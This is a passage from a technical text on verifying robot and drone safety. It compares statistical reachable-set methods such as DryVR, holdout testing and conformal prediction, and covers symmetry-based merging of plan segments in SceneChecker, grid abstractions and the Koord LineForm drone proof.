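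This argument is valid for a line that somebody chose before drawing the points. DryVR chooses its line afterwards, to fit those very points. Each particular bad line is unlikely to pass, but there are infinitely many bad lines, and the tool looks for one that passes. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, quote a theorem that allows for this by counting the fitted numbers. For two of them, ln K and γ, it requires

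(1 − ε)ᵏ + kε(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ δ.

The theorem requires 920 points for the same 1% bound and 99.9% confidence. With 691 points, the confidence is only 99.2%. The original formula does apply to a separate check, in which an engineer fixes the line first and then draws 691 new points. If all of them lie on or below the line, the 1% bound holds with 99.9% confidence.

The points must also be independent. Twenty simulations form 190 pairs, which give 190,000 points at 1,000 recorded moments each, but all of these points depend on the same 20 starting states. If every draw needs its own pair of simulations, 691 draws take 1,382 simulations, whereas DryVR typically uses 10 to 20.

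Fan and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. For each of dozens of modes, the researchers learned a bound from a few runs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The bound held for 96% of the test points with more than 10 training runs, and for over 99.9% with more than 20.

However, these figures give the share of recorded moments at which the bound holds, and a safety proof requires it to hold throughout each run. If each run has 1,000 recorded moments, a bound that fails once for every pair still scores 99.9%. That one failure could come at the peak of an overshoot, when the drone is nearest the boundary.

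DryVR's soundness theorem assumes that the learned functions are true discrepancy functions. If they are, a verdict of "safe" is correct. The statistics concern only how likely that assumption is to be nearly right.

### Starts that the samples miss

The probability in the guarantee refers to the distribution from which the tool draws its starting states. Suppose a robot can start anywhere in a one-metre square, and a cable on the floor affects only starts in a 3 cm by 3 cm corner. A uniform random start has a 0.09% chance of falling in that corner, so a sample of 691 starts misses it more than half the time. A set that ignores the cable can easily meet a 1% error limit.

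But if the robot's charging dock is in that corner, every trip begins there. The 1% figure, which was correct for uniformly random starts, doesn't apply to this robot. The same problem arises when a program chooses where each round begins, because its choices may not resemble the samples.

The rare runs that a set misses can also end far outside it. If one run in a thousand hits the cable and skids three metres, a set that covers 99.9% of runs may be three metres too small.

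### Differences between the simulator and the robot

Samples from a simulator show how the simulated vehicle behaves, which may differ from how the real one behaves. In CyPhyHouse, Ghosh and colleagues simplified the position controller supplied with the vehicle models, and users can choose simplified models for speed or the original ones for accuracy. If the simplified drone settles faster than the real one, more samples will make an engineer more confident in the results without correcting that difference. Fan and colleagues also assume for simplicity that the simulator returns exact states. They note that simulations with guaranteed error bounds would remove this assumption, but such bounds cover only errors in solving the equations, not errors in the equations themselves.

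Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound a related gap, the one between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They treat this gap as a disturbance whose limit depends on the state and the command. An engineer can then work with the simple model plus the disturbance, much as the cart's model allowed for bumps in the track. Bounding the remaining gap, between the simulator and the machine, requires tests on hardware.

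### Combining many sets

A safety proof usually needs many sets, any of which could be wrong. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong. If an engineer computes 100 sets with 99.9% confidence each, that probability could be as high as 100 × 0.1% = 10%, so the joint guarantee is only 90%. Independent samples would raise it only to about 90.5% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

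Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples because the number of samples depends on the logarithm of δ. To be 99.9% sure of all 100 sets together, the engineer needs to be 99.999% sure of each one. With the separate check, this takes 1,152 points per set instead of 691.

A smaller error requires many more points. If each set may miss 1% of behaviour, a robot that passes through 100 of them has a total error bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. For a total of 1%, each set may miss only 0.01%, which takes about 69,000 points per set. This bound also assumes that the starts in every round follow the sampled distribution.

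The confidence depends on the number of learned functions, because each function is either right or wrong regardless of how many sets rely on it. DryVR learns a new function for every starting set in every mode, so splitting the starting set to get a tighter result also adds functions that could be wrong.

The difference between confidence and error is especially clear in a proof by induction. Fan and colleagues show that if all the states at the end of a cycle lie within the set where it began, repeating the cycle adds no new states. In their engine controller, the ratio of air to fuel ranged from 14.68 to 14.71 at the start of a cycle and from 14.69 to 14.70 at the end, and the other variables stayed within their starting ranges. The result covers any number of cycles if the learned functions are true everywhere, but if they may miss one run in 10,000, the error bound reaches 100% after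 10,000 cycles.

### Fitting a set and testing it separately

Newer methods usually fit a set directly to the sampled states, without first learning a discrepancy function. Scenario optimisation takes a family of shapes, such as ellipsoids, and finds the smallest member that contains every sample. DryVR's search for the lowest line above the points is a small problem of the same type. The theorem with the fitted numbers comes from this field, and it requires more samples for shapes with more adjustable parameters.

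The holdout method doesn't require counting parameters. An engineer fits a set to some of the runs, then counts how many of the remaining runs fall outside it. The short proof is valid because the set is fixed before the test. If none of the M test runs falls outside the set, the error is at most ln(1/δ)/M, which is DryVR's formula rearranged. If some do, a standard calculation with the binomial distribution gives a larger bound.

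Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, tried this on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. They had 3,000 runs of five seconds each and demanded that the bound be wrong with a probability of at most one in a billion. The way they divided the runs mattered a great deal:

| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | Error bound |
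|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 76.5% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.9% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% |

The set fitted to only 10 runs was too small. Passing only 10 test runs also proves little, because a set that misses 87.4% of runs would still pass them all about once in a billion attempts.

For comparison, Dietrich and colleagues also used all 3,000 runs for fitting and applied a scenario method called wait-and-judge, which removes each run in turn and solves the problem again to count how many runs determine the shape. This gave an error bound of 5.1% and took about five and a half hours, whereas the holdout method took less than a minute.

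These sets describe the drone only at the end of the five seconds. A guard-reachset pair must also include the states in between, so Dietrich and colleagues extend the method to whole periods.

### Conformal prediction

Unlike the holdout method, which only evaluates a set, conformal prediction adjusts the set so that it contains a new run with at least a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer has a rough set for the drone's final position and 99 new runs. For each run, the engineer calculates how much the set would have to grow or shrink for its edge to pass through that run's final position. The engineer then sorts the 99 results from most shrinkage to most growth and resizes the set by the 90th. The new set contains the final position of a further run with a probability of at least 90%.

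That 90% is an average over all the batches of 99 runs the engineer might have drawn. The true figure for a single batch varies, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A guarantee for the batch actually drawn needs either a larger set or more runs.

The 2026 comparison by Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak shows that conformal prediction and a version of scenario optimisation that discards the most extreme samples can produce identical sets with matching guarantees. All the methods they compare assume independent samples from one fixed distribution. The scenario version also requires a convex problem, unlike the other two methods.

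They find that a conformal guarantee based on the number of failures observed is looser than a holdout bound, because the engineer has to allow for every number that could have occurred. If all of 1,000 test runs pass and the engineer wants 99.9% confidence, the holdout bound is 0.69% and the conformal bound is 1.37%. Conformal prediction therefore suits an engineer who needs a set at a chosen level, and the holdout method suits one who already has a set and wants to know how good it is.

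*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) builds a separate set for each time step, with its own error rate, so an engineer can check safety step by step. The safety result for a whole run assumes a guarantee that covers all the steps together. With only the per-step error rates, the engineer would have to add them up, and 100 steps at 0.1% each would give a guarantee of only 90% for the whole run.

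### Zonotopes from recorded data

Other methods use the samples to build a model and then apply the set calculations for known dynamics. If measurement errors and disturbances have a known limit, the data narrow down the possible models. Suppose a robot's distance from its target is multiplied by an unknown factor a in each step, with an error of at most 0.1. If the distance goes from 10 to 6.1, a must lie between 0.60 and 0.62. Another step from 10 must therefore end between 5.9 and 6.3. With several variables, the factor becomes a matrix, and a matrix zonotope can store the possible matrices. The resulting set is guaranteed to contain the true next state as long as the form of the model and the error limit are correct.

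When no such limit is known, an engineer can estimate one. The method in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) fits a model by least squares and uses it to predict whole runs without correcting the prediction along the way. Conformal prediction then bounds the prediction errors, and zonotopes carry the starting states and inputs forward. The error bound has a statistical guarantee, so the final set has one too.

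### Worst-case and statistical sets compared

An abstraction must allow every move the real system can make. Only a worst-case enclosure guarantees this, because it contains every state allowed by the equations and their stated limits. The enclosure doesn't depend on how often each starting state occurs, and its error doesn't accumulate over rounds.

It is also the only practical option for very rare failures. An engineer would need about 690 million runs without a failure to show by sampling, with 99.9% confidence, that a drone leaves its computed set in fewer than one run in 100 million. At one second per run, this would take one computer almost 22 years.

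The main argument for statistical sets is that they can be computed for robots like Hsieh's race car. Fan and colleagues consider it usually infeasible to extract clean equations from the mix of code, diagrams and tables that describes a real control system. An enclosure computed from simplified equations would be guaranteed only for the simplified model of the car. Worst-case sets can also grow until they are useless, as CORA's did for the spacecraft docking problem.

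Statistical tests also work well with many variables. The 691 test runs are enough for a drone with 6 or 12 state variables, as long as no run fails. Dietrich and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that turning a statistical set into one that holds with certainty loses this advantage. The conversion requires an extra assumption, such as a known limit on how fast runs can separate, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten samples along each dimension, six variables require a million runs and twelve require a trillion.

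Worst-case sets are therefore better when an engineer trusts the equations and a tool can handle them, especially for a claim about every round. For a simulator, testing the finished set separately gives a clearer guarantee than DryVR's original sample bound, and it works with sets from both DryVR and newer methods.

An engineer can join both kinds of pair with "and" in one environment model, and an SMT solver treats them alike. But if a single statistical pair excludes a real move, the whole model excludes it too. Any safety theorem that uses the pair must therefore include the error, the confidence and the distribution of starts among its assumptions.

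## A vehicle crossing a large map, and how few sets can cover it

The race car's guard-reachset pair covers one small starting rectangle and one target. A program that sends a vehicle all over a warehouse needs guards for every start and target its invariant allows, because the environment model puts no limit on a vehicle that no guard covers. Suppose the floor is 20 metres square and an engineer divides it into 1-metre cells. The vehicle can start in any of the 400 cells and head for the centre of any cell, so there are 160,000 reachable sets to compute. At ten seconds each, one computer would need more than 18 days.

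Most of these trips are copies of one another. If the floor is uniform, a trip to a target 5 metres east and 3 metres north looks the same wherever it begins, so the tool needs only one set per displacement. Each coordinate of the displacement runs from −19 to 19, which gives 39 × 39 = 1,521 sets. Quarter turns and mirror images of a trip are also copies, so the tool needs only the displacements that go neither west nor south and at least as far east as north. There are 20 × 21/2 = 210 of these, and computing their sets takes 35 minutes.

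Turning trips by any angle would save little more, because only trips of equal length can be turned onto each other and the 210 displacements have 180 different lengths. A square cell turned by 37 degrees also doesn't line up with the grid, so the tool would have to start from a disc around the cell, which would produce a larger set.

Guaranteed limits on the program's commands can matter more. If the program never sends a target more than 3 metres away along either axis, ten sets are enough. Hidden variables increase the number of sets needed. Splitting the vehicle's starting heading into eight ranges of 45 degrees raises the 160,000 sets to 1.28 million and the 210 to 1,521.

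### When one trajectory gives another

A symmetry consists of a map γ that moves states and a map ρ that moves commands. Together they must turn every trajectory into another valid trajectory:

γ(ξ(x₀, u, t)) = ξ(γ(x₀), ρ(u), t).

On the left, the vehicle drives first and γ moves the result. On the right, γ moves the starting state and the vehicle then drives under the moved command. Sibai, Li and Mitra (2020), in *SceneChecker*, give a test for dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x, u):

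Dγ(x)·f(x, u) = f(γ(x), ρ(u)),

where Dγ is the matrix of partial derivatives of γ. By the chain rule, the left side is the velocity of the moved trajectory. If it equals the right side, the moved trajectory obeys the same differential equation, and since that equation has only one solution from each start, it is the trajectory the vehicle would follow from γ(x₀).

The turning vehicle passes this test. Written with its actual heading φ and its commanded heading c, its equations are

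dx/dt = 10 cos φ, dy/dt = 10 sin φ, dφ/dt = c − φ.

A quarter turn to the left sends (x, y, φ) to (−y, x, φ + π/2) and c to c + π/2. Turning the three rates of change gives −10 sin φ, 10 cos φ and c − φ. Evaluating the equations at the turned state gives the same three values, because cos(φ + π/2) = −sin φ and sin(φ + π/2) = cos φ.

Since the equality holds for every trajectory, it also holds for sets of them:

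Reach(γ(X₀), ρ(U₀), [0, T]) = γ(Reach(X₀, U₀, [0, T])).

An engineer can move an over-approximation in the same way, by substituting γ⁻¹(x′) for x′ in its predicate. A vehicle that starts at the origin with a heading within 0.5 rad of the commanded heading, due east, stays in the box 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 10 and −3.2 ≤ y′ ≤ 3.2. Replacing x′ by y′ and y′ by −x′ gives the box for a vehicle commanded to head north, 0 ≤ y′ ≤ 10 and −3.2 ≤ x′ ≤ 3.2. If that vehicle starts at (7, 4) instead, the box is 4 ≤ y′ ≤ 14 and 3.8 ≤ x′ ≤ 10.2.

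A 45-degree turn tilts the box. An SMT solver can still use the box's four linear inequalities, but a tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the tilted box in an upright one with about twice the area.

For translations, one formula can replace all the copies. The cart's pair becomes

(−10.5 ≤ pos − tgt ≤ −9.5 and −0.2 ≤ v ≤ 0.2) implies −10.52 ≤ pos′ − tgt ≤ −5.64.

This is equivalent to joining guard-reachset pairs with "and", one pair for each possible target, so it never excludes a real move. It is not quite a guard-reachset pair itself, because tgt is an old value and Hsieh allows only new values in a reachset predicate.

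### What breaks the symmetry

Suppose an engineer rotates the vehicle's position and command but forgets the heading. The guard then admits a vehicle that faces east and has just received the command to go north. The copied box allows it to move at most 3.2 metres east, but the vehicle travels about 8 metres east while it turns. As with the cart's missing velocity, the pair is unsound because it excludes a real move.

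A steady 2 m/s wind from the west also breaks the quarter-turn symmetry, because a vehicle driving east now covers 12 metres in a round, while one driving north covers 10 and drifts 2 metres sideways. Translation still works because the wind is the same everywhere. Reflection across a line parallel to the wind also works, which leaves 39 × 20 = 780 sets for the warehouse. The engineer can instead allow for a 2 m/s wind from any direction, which restores all the symmetries and the count of 210 but makes every set looser.

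A uniform slope acts like the wind. A ramp or a wet patch also breaks translation symmetry, because the same command has different effects in different places. Hsieh names friction and slope among the factors that make vehicle dynamics hard to model. Sensors matter too, because a pair also describes what the program reads. A position reading shifts with the vehicle, but a reading of the distance to the nearest wall depends on where the walls are.

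The low-level controller can also break the symmetry. One of the quadrotor controllers that Sibai and colleagues tested is a neural network whose input is the difference between the drone's state and a reference path. Shifting both by the same amount does not change the network's output, but rotating both does not always rotate its pitch and roll commands to match. They therefore rotated the drone's state to a standard orientation, ran the network there, and rotated its command back. This gives the patched controller rotational symmetry by construction, but a proof that relies on that symmetry applies only to drones that use the patch.

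Sibai and colleagues' tool does not check the symmetry that a user supplies. They checked the differential equations for their own vehicles by hand. For a simulator without equations, they suggest sampling, which would add another statistical assumption to the safety proof.

### Merging the segments of a plan

The tool, also called SceneChecker, checks whether a vehicle can safely follow a plan through a map with fixed obstacles. A plan is a network of waypoints joined by straight segments. Planning software chooses segments that avoid the obstacles but ignores the vehicle's dynamics, so the vehicle may swing wide at a corner and hit one.

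SceneChecker moves and turns each segment so that it lies on the horizontal axis and ends at the origin. Segments of equal length then coincide, and one abstract segment replaces them. The obstacles near each original segment move with it, so the abstract segment has all of them around it. When the vehicle reaches the origin, its state jumps to where it would be relative to the next segment. The abstract segment does not include which corner the vehicle is turning, so the model allows the jumps for every possible corner.

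The merged scenario is an abstraction of the original. If its reachable sets miss the merged obstacles, the vehicle is safe on the whole plan. Sibai and Mitra (2020) prove this in *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* with a simulation relation, the same kind of argument used to extend the geofence proof to a more realistic vehicle.

SceneChecker explores the merged scenario one abstract segment at a time. It remembers which starting states it has already covered and computes sets only for new ones. If no new starting states appear, the search is complete, no matter how many more segments the vehicle drives. Sibai and Mitra show that this works even if the vehicle visits an endless sequence of different segments. The search has in effect found an inductive invariant, expressed relative to the current segment.

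### Splitting a merged segment after a false alarm

Merging can make the analysis report collisions that never happen. Suppose a plan has 10-metre segments joined by left and right turns. After a right turn, the car still faces to the left of its new segment and swings up to 2 metres left. After a left turn, it swings right. One segment has a pillar 1.5 metres to its left, but the car always enters this segment by a left turn, so it misses the pillar. Merging leaves a single segment that the car can enter by either turn, and the reachable set after a right turn hits the pillar.

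SceneChecker then splits the abstract segment into two, each standing for half of the original segments. It divides the obstacles and jumps accordingly and restarts the search. The false alarm disappears once the pillar's group contains no segment that follows a right turn. If the abstract segment that hits an obstacle already stands for only one original segment, SceneChecker splits an abstract segment that leads to it.

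Every split leaves a valid abstraction, so a "safe" result is correct at any stage if the symmetry and the computed sets are correct. In the worst case, splitting restores the original plan, so any proof the same reachability tool could have found without merging can still be found. SceneChecker cannot report that a plan is unsafe. It returns "unknown" when it has nothing left to split, and if the plan is unsafe, it may make many useless splits first.

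### Run times with and without symmetry

Sibai and colleagues tested a car with three state variables and a quadrotor with six. They computed the sets with DryVR, which works from simulated runs, and Flow\*, which works from nonlinear differential equations. They also ran each tool on the original plans. The times below are in minutes and are for conventional controllers, with a limit of 120.

| Vehicle | Segments | Sets computed | DryVR with symmetry | DryVR alone | Flow\* with symmetry | Flow\* alone |
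|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 140 | 1 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Car | 458 | 1 | 4.3 | 75 | 4.3 | 73 |
| Car | 520 | 7 | 4.5 | 95 | 5.0 | 62 |
| Car, more obstacles | 520 | 39 | 8.9 | 95 | 32 | 61 |
| Quadrotor | 458 | 1 | 5.9 | 45 | 63 | over 120 |
| Quadrotor | 520 | 1 | 3.3 | 56 | 35 | over 120 |
| Quadrotor, changing altitude | 280 | 36 | 3.1 | 4.9 | over 120 | over 120 |

A single reachable set covered all 458 segments of one plan. DryVR computed the car's set in about 2.4 seconds, so almost all of the 4.3 minutes was spent on other work. The gain is smaller when the merged scenario needs many splits, as with the extra obstacles, or has less symmetry. A drone behaves differently when climbing than when flying level, so plans that change altitude merge into a larger number of abstract segments.

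Using every available symmetry is not always fastest. For a quadrotor with a neural-network controller on the 520-segment plan, translations alone gave seven abstract segments, which SceneChecker verified in 5.3 minutes without any splits. Adding rotations gave one abstract segment, but SceneChecker split it six times, which brought the number back to seven, and verification took 8.1 minutes. On the 458-segment plan, adding rotations reduced the time from 17 minutes to 14.

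These plans suit the method because their segments have few different lengths. A plan with 520 different lengths would not merge at all under this scheme. Sibai and colleagues offer a version that merges by waypoint, but it can use only translations. They leave moving obstacles to future work.

Symmetry also helps when sets are learned from simulations, because each extra set lowers the joint confidence that all of them are correct. Using one set for every segment avoids this, but any error in that set then applies across the whole map.

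### Grids of cells

Another way to cover a map is to divide the whole state space into finitely many cells and work out, for each cell and command, which cells can come next. DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, use a uniform grid with spacing η and a fixed time step τ. From the centre q of a cell, they follow the trajectory under command u for one step. A cell with centre q′ is a possible successor if

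|q′ − ξ(q, u, τ)| ≤ β(η/2, τ) + η/2.

Like DryVR's discrepancy function, β bounds how far apart two trajectories can be after time τ, so β(η/2, τ) covers every starting point in the cell. The last term adds half the width of the next cell. The result is a formula such as "if the robot is in cell 0 and the command is forward, it is next in cell 1 or cell 2". This resembles a guard-reachset pair in which the guard is one cell and the reachset predicate is a list of cells.

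The list covers only the end of the step, so checking the grid alone would miss a collision partway through. To prevent this, DeCastro and colleagues enlarge the forbidden regions by at least the maximum distance the robot can move in one step.

The extra cells let an algorithm search the entire model without an invariant from an engineer. The algorithm can even construct the robot program. DeCastro and colleagues treat this as a game in which the environment chooses the sensor readings, the program chooses a command, and the environment then chooses one of the possible next cells. The program must win whatever the environment chooses.

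#### How the number of cells grows

With 100 divisions per variable, a model of a car with three variables has a million cells, and a model of a quadrotor with six has a trillion. DeCastro and colleagues use a vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading in their demonstration, in a workspace measuring 5 by 5. Their model, which also divides up the two command variables, has 2.2 million states.

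This vehicle moves the same way wherever it is, so a tool can compute the successors once for each heading and command and copy them across the floor. This symmetry reduces the number of reachable sets to compute, but the search still has to handle every cell.

#### False paths

Suppose a robot moves exactly 1.3 metres along a line in each step, and the cells are 1 metre wide with centres at 0, 1, 2 and so on. A robot in cell 0 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so after one step it is between 0.8 and 1.8, a range that overlaps cells 1 and 2. The same holds from every cell, so the model allows an advance of one or two cells in each step. Ten steps after starting in cell 0, the real robot is in cell 13, but the model allows any cell from 10 to 20.

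As in predicate abstraction, each step allows for the robot being anywhere in its cell. If a gate in cell 9 closes after eight steps, the real robot is already past it, at 9.9 metres or further. But the model also has a path to cell 8, which leaves the robot in front of the gate, so the proof fails. Using cells 0.2 metres wide narrows the model's range after ten steps from 10–20 metres to about 12–14, but requires 25 times as many cells on a two-dimensional floor.

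In the game, each false path gives the environment another move. DeCastro and colleagues' vehicle cannot stop. It has to keep visiting a stockroom and two workstations but must not enter a workstation that somebody else occupies. The algorithm found no winning program, because a workstation might become occupied when the vehicle was too close to turn away.

It then proposed extra assumptions for the user to accept or reject. One is that nobody occupies the first workstation while the robot is within 1.32 metres of it, and another is the same for the second workstation, with a distance of 1.44 metres. Computing these assumptions took 17 minutes. The distances are deliberately cautious, and false paths may make them larger. With these assumptions and one that the environment won't block the robot forever, the algorithm found a program. The guarantee no longer applies if somebody steps into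 the first workstation when the robot is a metre away.

### Making cells only where the robot can go

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a method for checking a neural network that has learned to choose among a few actions. MOSAIC starts with boxes of initial states rather than a fixed grid, and splits each box until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. Interval arithmetic then gives a box that contains every successor of the states in that piece, and the process repeats from the new box.

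The successor box has to account for the inside of a piece as well as its corners. For headings from −0.5 to 0.5 rad, the cosine is 0.88 at both ends but 1 in the middle. A tool that calculated the motion only at the corners would miss the fastest forward motion.

Bacci and Parker also allow for faults. Each action has a 20% chance of happening twice, and they compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within seven steps. For a pendulum with two state variables, the model had up to about 160,000 abstract states. A pole balancing on a cart has four variables but needed only about 75,000. Building only the boxes that the system can reach weakens the link between the number of variables and the size of the model, but even seven steps took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the pole on a cart.

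When the failure bound for an initial box is too high, MOSAIC splits that box and recomputes what follows from it. On the pendulum, 50 such refinements increased the model to about 225,000 states and revealed new starting regions with a low bound.

In *Structural Abstraction and Selective Refinement for Formal Verification*, Luckeneder, Hoch and Kaindl (2025) refine a map of obstacles instead. Because their robot arm moves objects between trays along a fixed path, they do not compute reachable sets. They divide the space around the arm into small blocks and mark a block as solid if any part of it contains an obstacle. Coarse blocks therefore make obstacles look larger than they are but never leave any out. With only two blocks along each axis, the arm appears to collide before it has moved.

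Doubling the number of blocks along each axis multiplies the total by eight. With 32 blocks per axis, a model checker took about 19 minutes to find a collision, and with 64 it took about 50 hours. With 128 (about 2.1 million blocks in total), it crashed after a couple of days. Luckeneder and colleagues instead start with four per axis. When the model checker finds a collision, their program splits the block where it happened into eight and runs the model checker again. If a block at the finest resolution still causes a collision, the program reports it as real.

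The program found a collision at the finest resolution in about three minutes, after 35 splits. Proving that the arm was safe when all obstacles were out of its reach also took about three minutes. In a third version, the arm passed so close to the table that it appeared to collide at 64 blocks per axis but not at 128. That proof took 27 minutes because the program had to rule out many false collisions through refinement. SceneChecker slowed down for a similar reason when Sibai and colleagues added obstacles to the car's plan.

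## Drones forming a line under one shared program

When several robots run the same program and read each other's positions, each robot's next move depends on what the others have just done. A safety proof must therefore cover every order in which they might act, as well as their motion. *Koord* (Ghosh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language for such groups and a method for verifying the program and the motion separately.

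Their main example, LineForm, makes a group of drones line up at equal distances. The drones have numbers from 0 to N − 1 and share a list x. Each drone can read every entry in the list but write only its own. In each round, drone i does the following:

1. It writes its current position into x[i].
2. Unless it is at one end of the line, it sets its target to the midpoint between x[i − 1] and x[i + 1], the entries of its two neighbours.

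The two end drones stay where they are. Suppose they are at 0 and 12 metres, and the two inner drones are at 1 and 5 metres. If the inner drones could reach their targets at once, they would move to 2.5 and 6.5 metres, then to 3.25 and 7.25. Each move would halve their distance from the evenly spaced positions, 4 and 8.

The program refers only to positions and targets. A separate module, Motion, turns the target into movement. It has different versions for drones and model race cars, so the same program runs on both. A round lasts 0.1 seconds by default in CyPhyHouse, the toolset Ghosh and colleagues use to run Koord programs. A round must be long enough for every drone's new entry to reach the others by radio.

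The safety requirement is again a geofence. The proof does not cover collisions between drones, or whether the line ever forms.

### The program's half of the proof

Let F(p) mean that the point p lies inside the fence. Hsieh uses this invariant:

Inv: for every drone i, F(posᵢ) and F(tgtᵢ) and F(x[i]).

The condition on targets serves the same purpose as the auxiliary predicate Aux in the example of the vehicle moving between home and work. Because Inv includes this condition, no separate Aux is needed.

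Koord has a precise mathematical definition, so software can run a program on symbols instead of numbers and produce its transition relation automatically. For an inner drone, the solver Z3 then looks for values that satisfy

Inv ∧ tgtᵢ′ = (x[i − 1] + x[i + 1])/2 ∧ x′[i] = posᵢ ∧ ¬Inv′,

where all other variables keep their values. Z3 finds none. The new target is the midpoint of two points inside a rectangle, so it is inside too, and the new entry is a copy of a position that was already inside.

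The end drones need separate treatment because the program never gives them a target. Hsieh adds a second event for them that changes nothing, and his invariant requires their initial targets to be inside the fence. Ghosh and colleagues' 2020 formula applies only to the inner drones, so by itself it proves nothing about the two at the ends.

### Checking each event separately

Within a round, the drones can act in any order. The order can affect the result if one drone reads an entry that another has just changed. Three drones can act in six possible orders, and 15 drones in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion. Hsieh calculates that the size of a formula covering every order grows in proportion to N! × N × n, where N is the number of drones and n is the number of events in the program. For 15 drones and two events, that is about 3.9 × 10¹³ terms.

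The proof avoids this by checking each event of each drone separately, starting from any state that satisfies Inv. If every event preserves Inv, the order in which the drones act does not matter, because each drone starts from a state that satisfies Inv and leaves Inv true for the next. This takes 15 × 2 = 30 checks.

The shortcut requires Inv to hold after every event. Suppose two robots each switch a lamp on or off once per round, and the proposed invariant is that both lamps are in the same state. The invariant holds at the end of every round but not when only the first robot has acted, so the separate check rejects it. An engineer would have to describe the intermediate states as well. LineForm doesn't have this problem because each drone's update keeps everything inside the fence.

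Ghosh and colleagues report these times for drones that move along a line:

| Drones | Running the program on symbols (s) | Building and solving the formula (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 32.3 |
| 15 | 5.2 | 53.9 |

The solving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of drones. Moving from one dimension to three adds less than two seconds, but the largest group tested in two or three dimensions had ten drones. Each run covers only one group size, although the argument about midpoints works for any number of drones.

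### The motion half of the proof

For the other half, Ghosh and colleagues introduce a controller assumption. It consists of two predicates and is a guard-reachset pair under another name:

- Gᵢ: F(posᵢ) and F(tgtᵢ)
- RSᵢ: F(posᵢ′)

If a drone and its target are both inside the fence, the drone stays inside throughout the round. Z3 looks for values that satisfy

Inv ∧ (Gᵢ implies RSᵢ, for every drone i) ∧ ¬Inv′,

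where only the positions change. Again there are none. Inv makes every Gᵢ true, so every RSᵢ is true, and the targets and shared entries are the same as before.

This step is almost trivial because the assumption is exactly what the proof requires. When Ghosh and colleagues first ran their prover without it, they got a counterexample because nothing limited where a drone could go next. The safety of the real drones therefore depends on whether their motors and controllers satisfy the assumption.

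To test it, they simulated the Hector quadrotor, the drone model from the race car example, and computed its reachable set with DryVR, which gives a statistical guarantee. With the first controller, the drone overshot its target and the set crossed the fence, which violated the assumption. They then changed the controller's gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to an error, so the drone settled faster and the new set stayed inside the fence.

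### A target on the fence

This check covers much less than the assumption, which applies to every start and every target inside the fence or on its edge. The simulated drones start in a small rectangle near one corner and fly to targets in another small rectangle near the opposite corner.

Ghosh and colleagues use the drone's symmetry to move the computed sets to starts and targets they did not simulate. However, the copies cover only trips of about the same length as the simulated ones. Shorter trips, such as the small corrections drones make when almost in line, need their own sets.

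The fence also stays in place when the set moves. Suppose the fence runs from 0 to 10 metres, and a drone flying from 1 to 8 overshoots by half a metre. It reaches 8.5 and passes the check. If the same trip is shifted by two metres, the drone flies from 3 to 10 and reaches 10.5, which is outside the fence. The assumption covers this trip because its target, 10 metres, is on the fence.

LineForm can produce such a target. If an operator places both end drones on the same edge of the fence, the line forms along that edge, so every inner drone's target is also on the edge.

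The 2020 paper also contains a stricter-looking assumption. It requires the drone to stay in the rectangle that has its position and its target at opposite corners:

pos(t) ∈ rect(pos, tgt) for every time t in the round.

Under this version, a drone that flies from 3 to 5 is not allowed to reach 5.1, however far away the fence is. The paper's case study and Hsieh's dissertation use the version with the fence, which appears to allow some overshoot in the middle.

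For a drone that moves the same way everywhere, the strict and fence versions are equivalent. The rectangle between two points inside the fence is itself inside the fence, so the strict version implies the fence version. If the drone overshoots on any trip that fits inside the fence, shifting the trip until its target is on the edge makes the drone cross the fence, so the fence version fails too. The symmetry was supposed to extend the successful check, but it also means that any such overshoot leads to a violation. Hsieh says the retuned drone overshoots less, so it may still violate both versions.

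The assumption also fails to account for velocity, as did the cart's unsound guard for "stop here". LineForm updates its targets every round, so most rounds begin with the drones already moving.

### Separate limits for each drone

In the example of the vehicle between home and work, keeping the two fixed targets away from the fence was enough to allow for overshoot. LineForm computes its targets from the drones' positions, so if two drones are at the edge of the fence, the drone between them may get a target there too.

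One repair is to give each drone its own limit. Suppose five drones form a line, the end drones hover exactly in place, and an inner drone overshoots its target by at most 17% of its distance from it. The following limits on sideways distance from the line then form an inductive invariant:

- The end drones stay on the line.
- The second and fourth drones stay within 0.71 metres of it.
- The middle drone stays within 1 metre of it.

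The middle drone's target is at most 0.71 metres from the line. In the worst case, the drone starts 1 metre out on the other side, so it has 1.71 metres to cover. It overshoots by 0.29 metres and ends up 1 metre from the line. The second drone's target is at most 0.5 metres out, because one of its neighbours is on the line. If it starts 0.71 metres out on the other side, it overshoots by 0.21 metres and ends up at its limit of 0.71 metres from the line. A fence 1 metre either side of the line is therefore safe.

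Longer lines allow less overshoot. In a line of 15 drones, the neighbours of the middle drone can be almost as far out as the middle drone, and the same calculation allows an overshoot of only about 1.3%. An engineer would then need a better controller or a more detailed invariant that rules out the worst combinations of positions. A check with moving drones would also need limits on their velocities.

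### Deliveries without collisions

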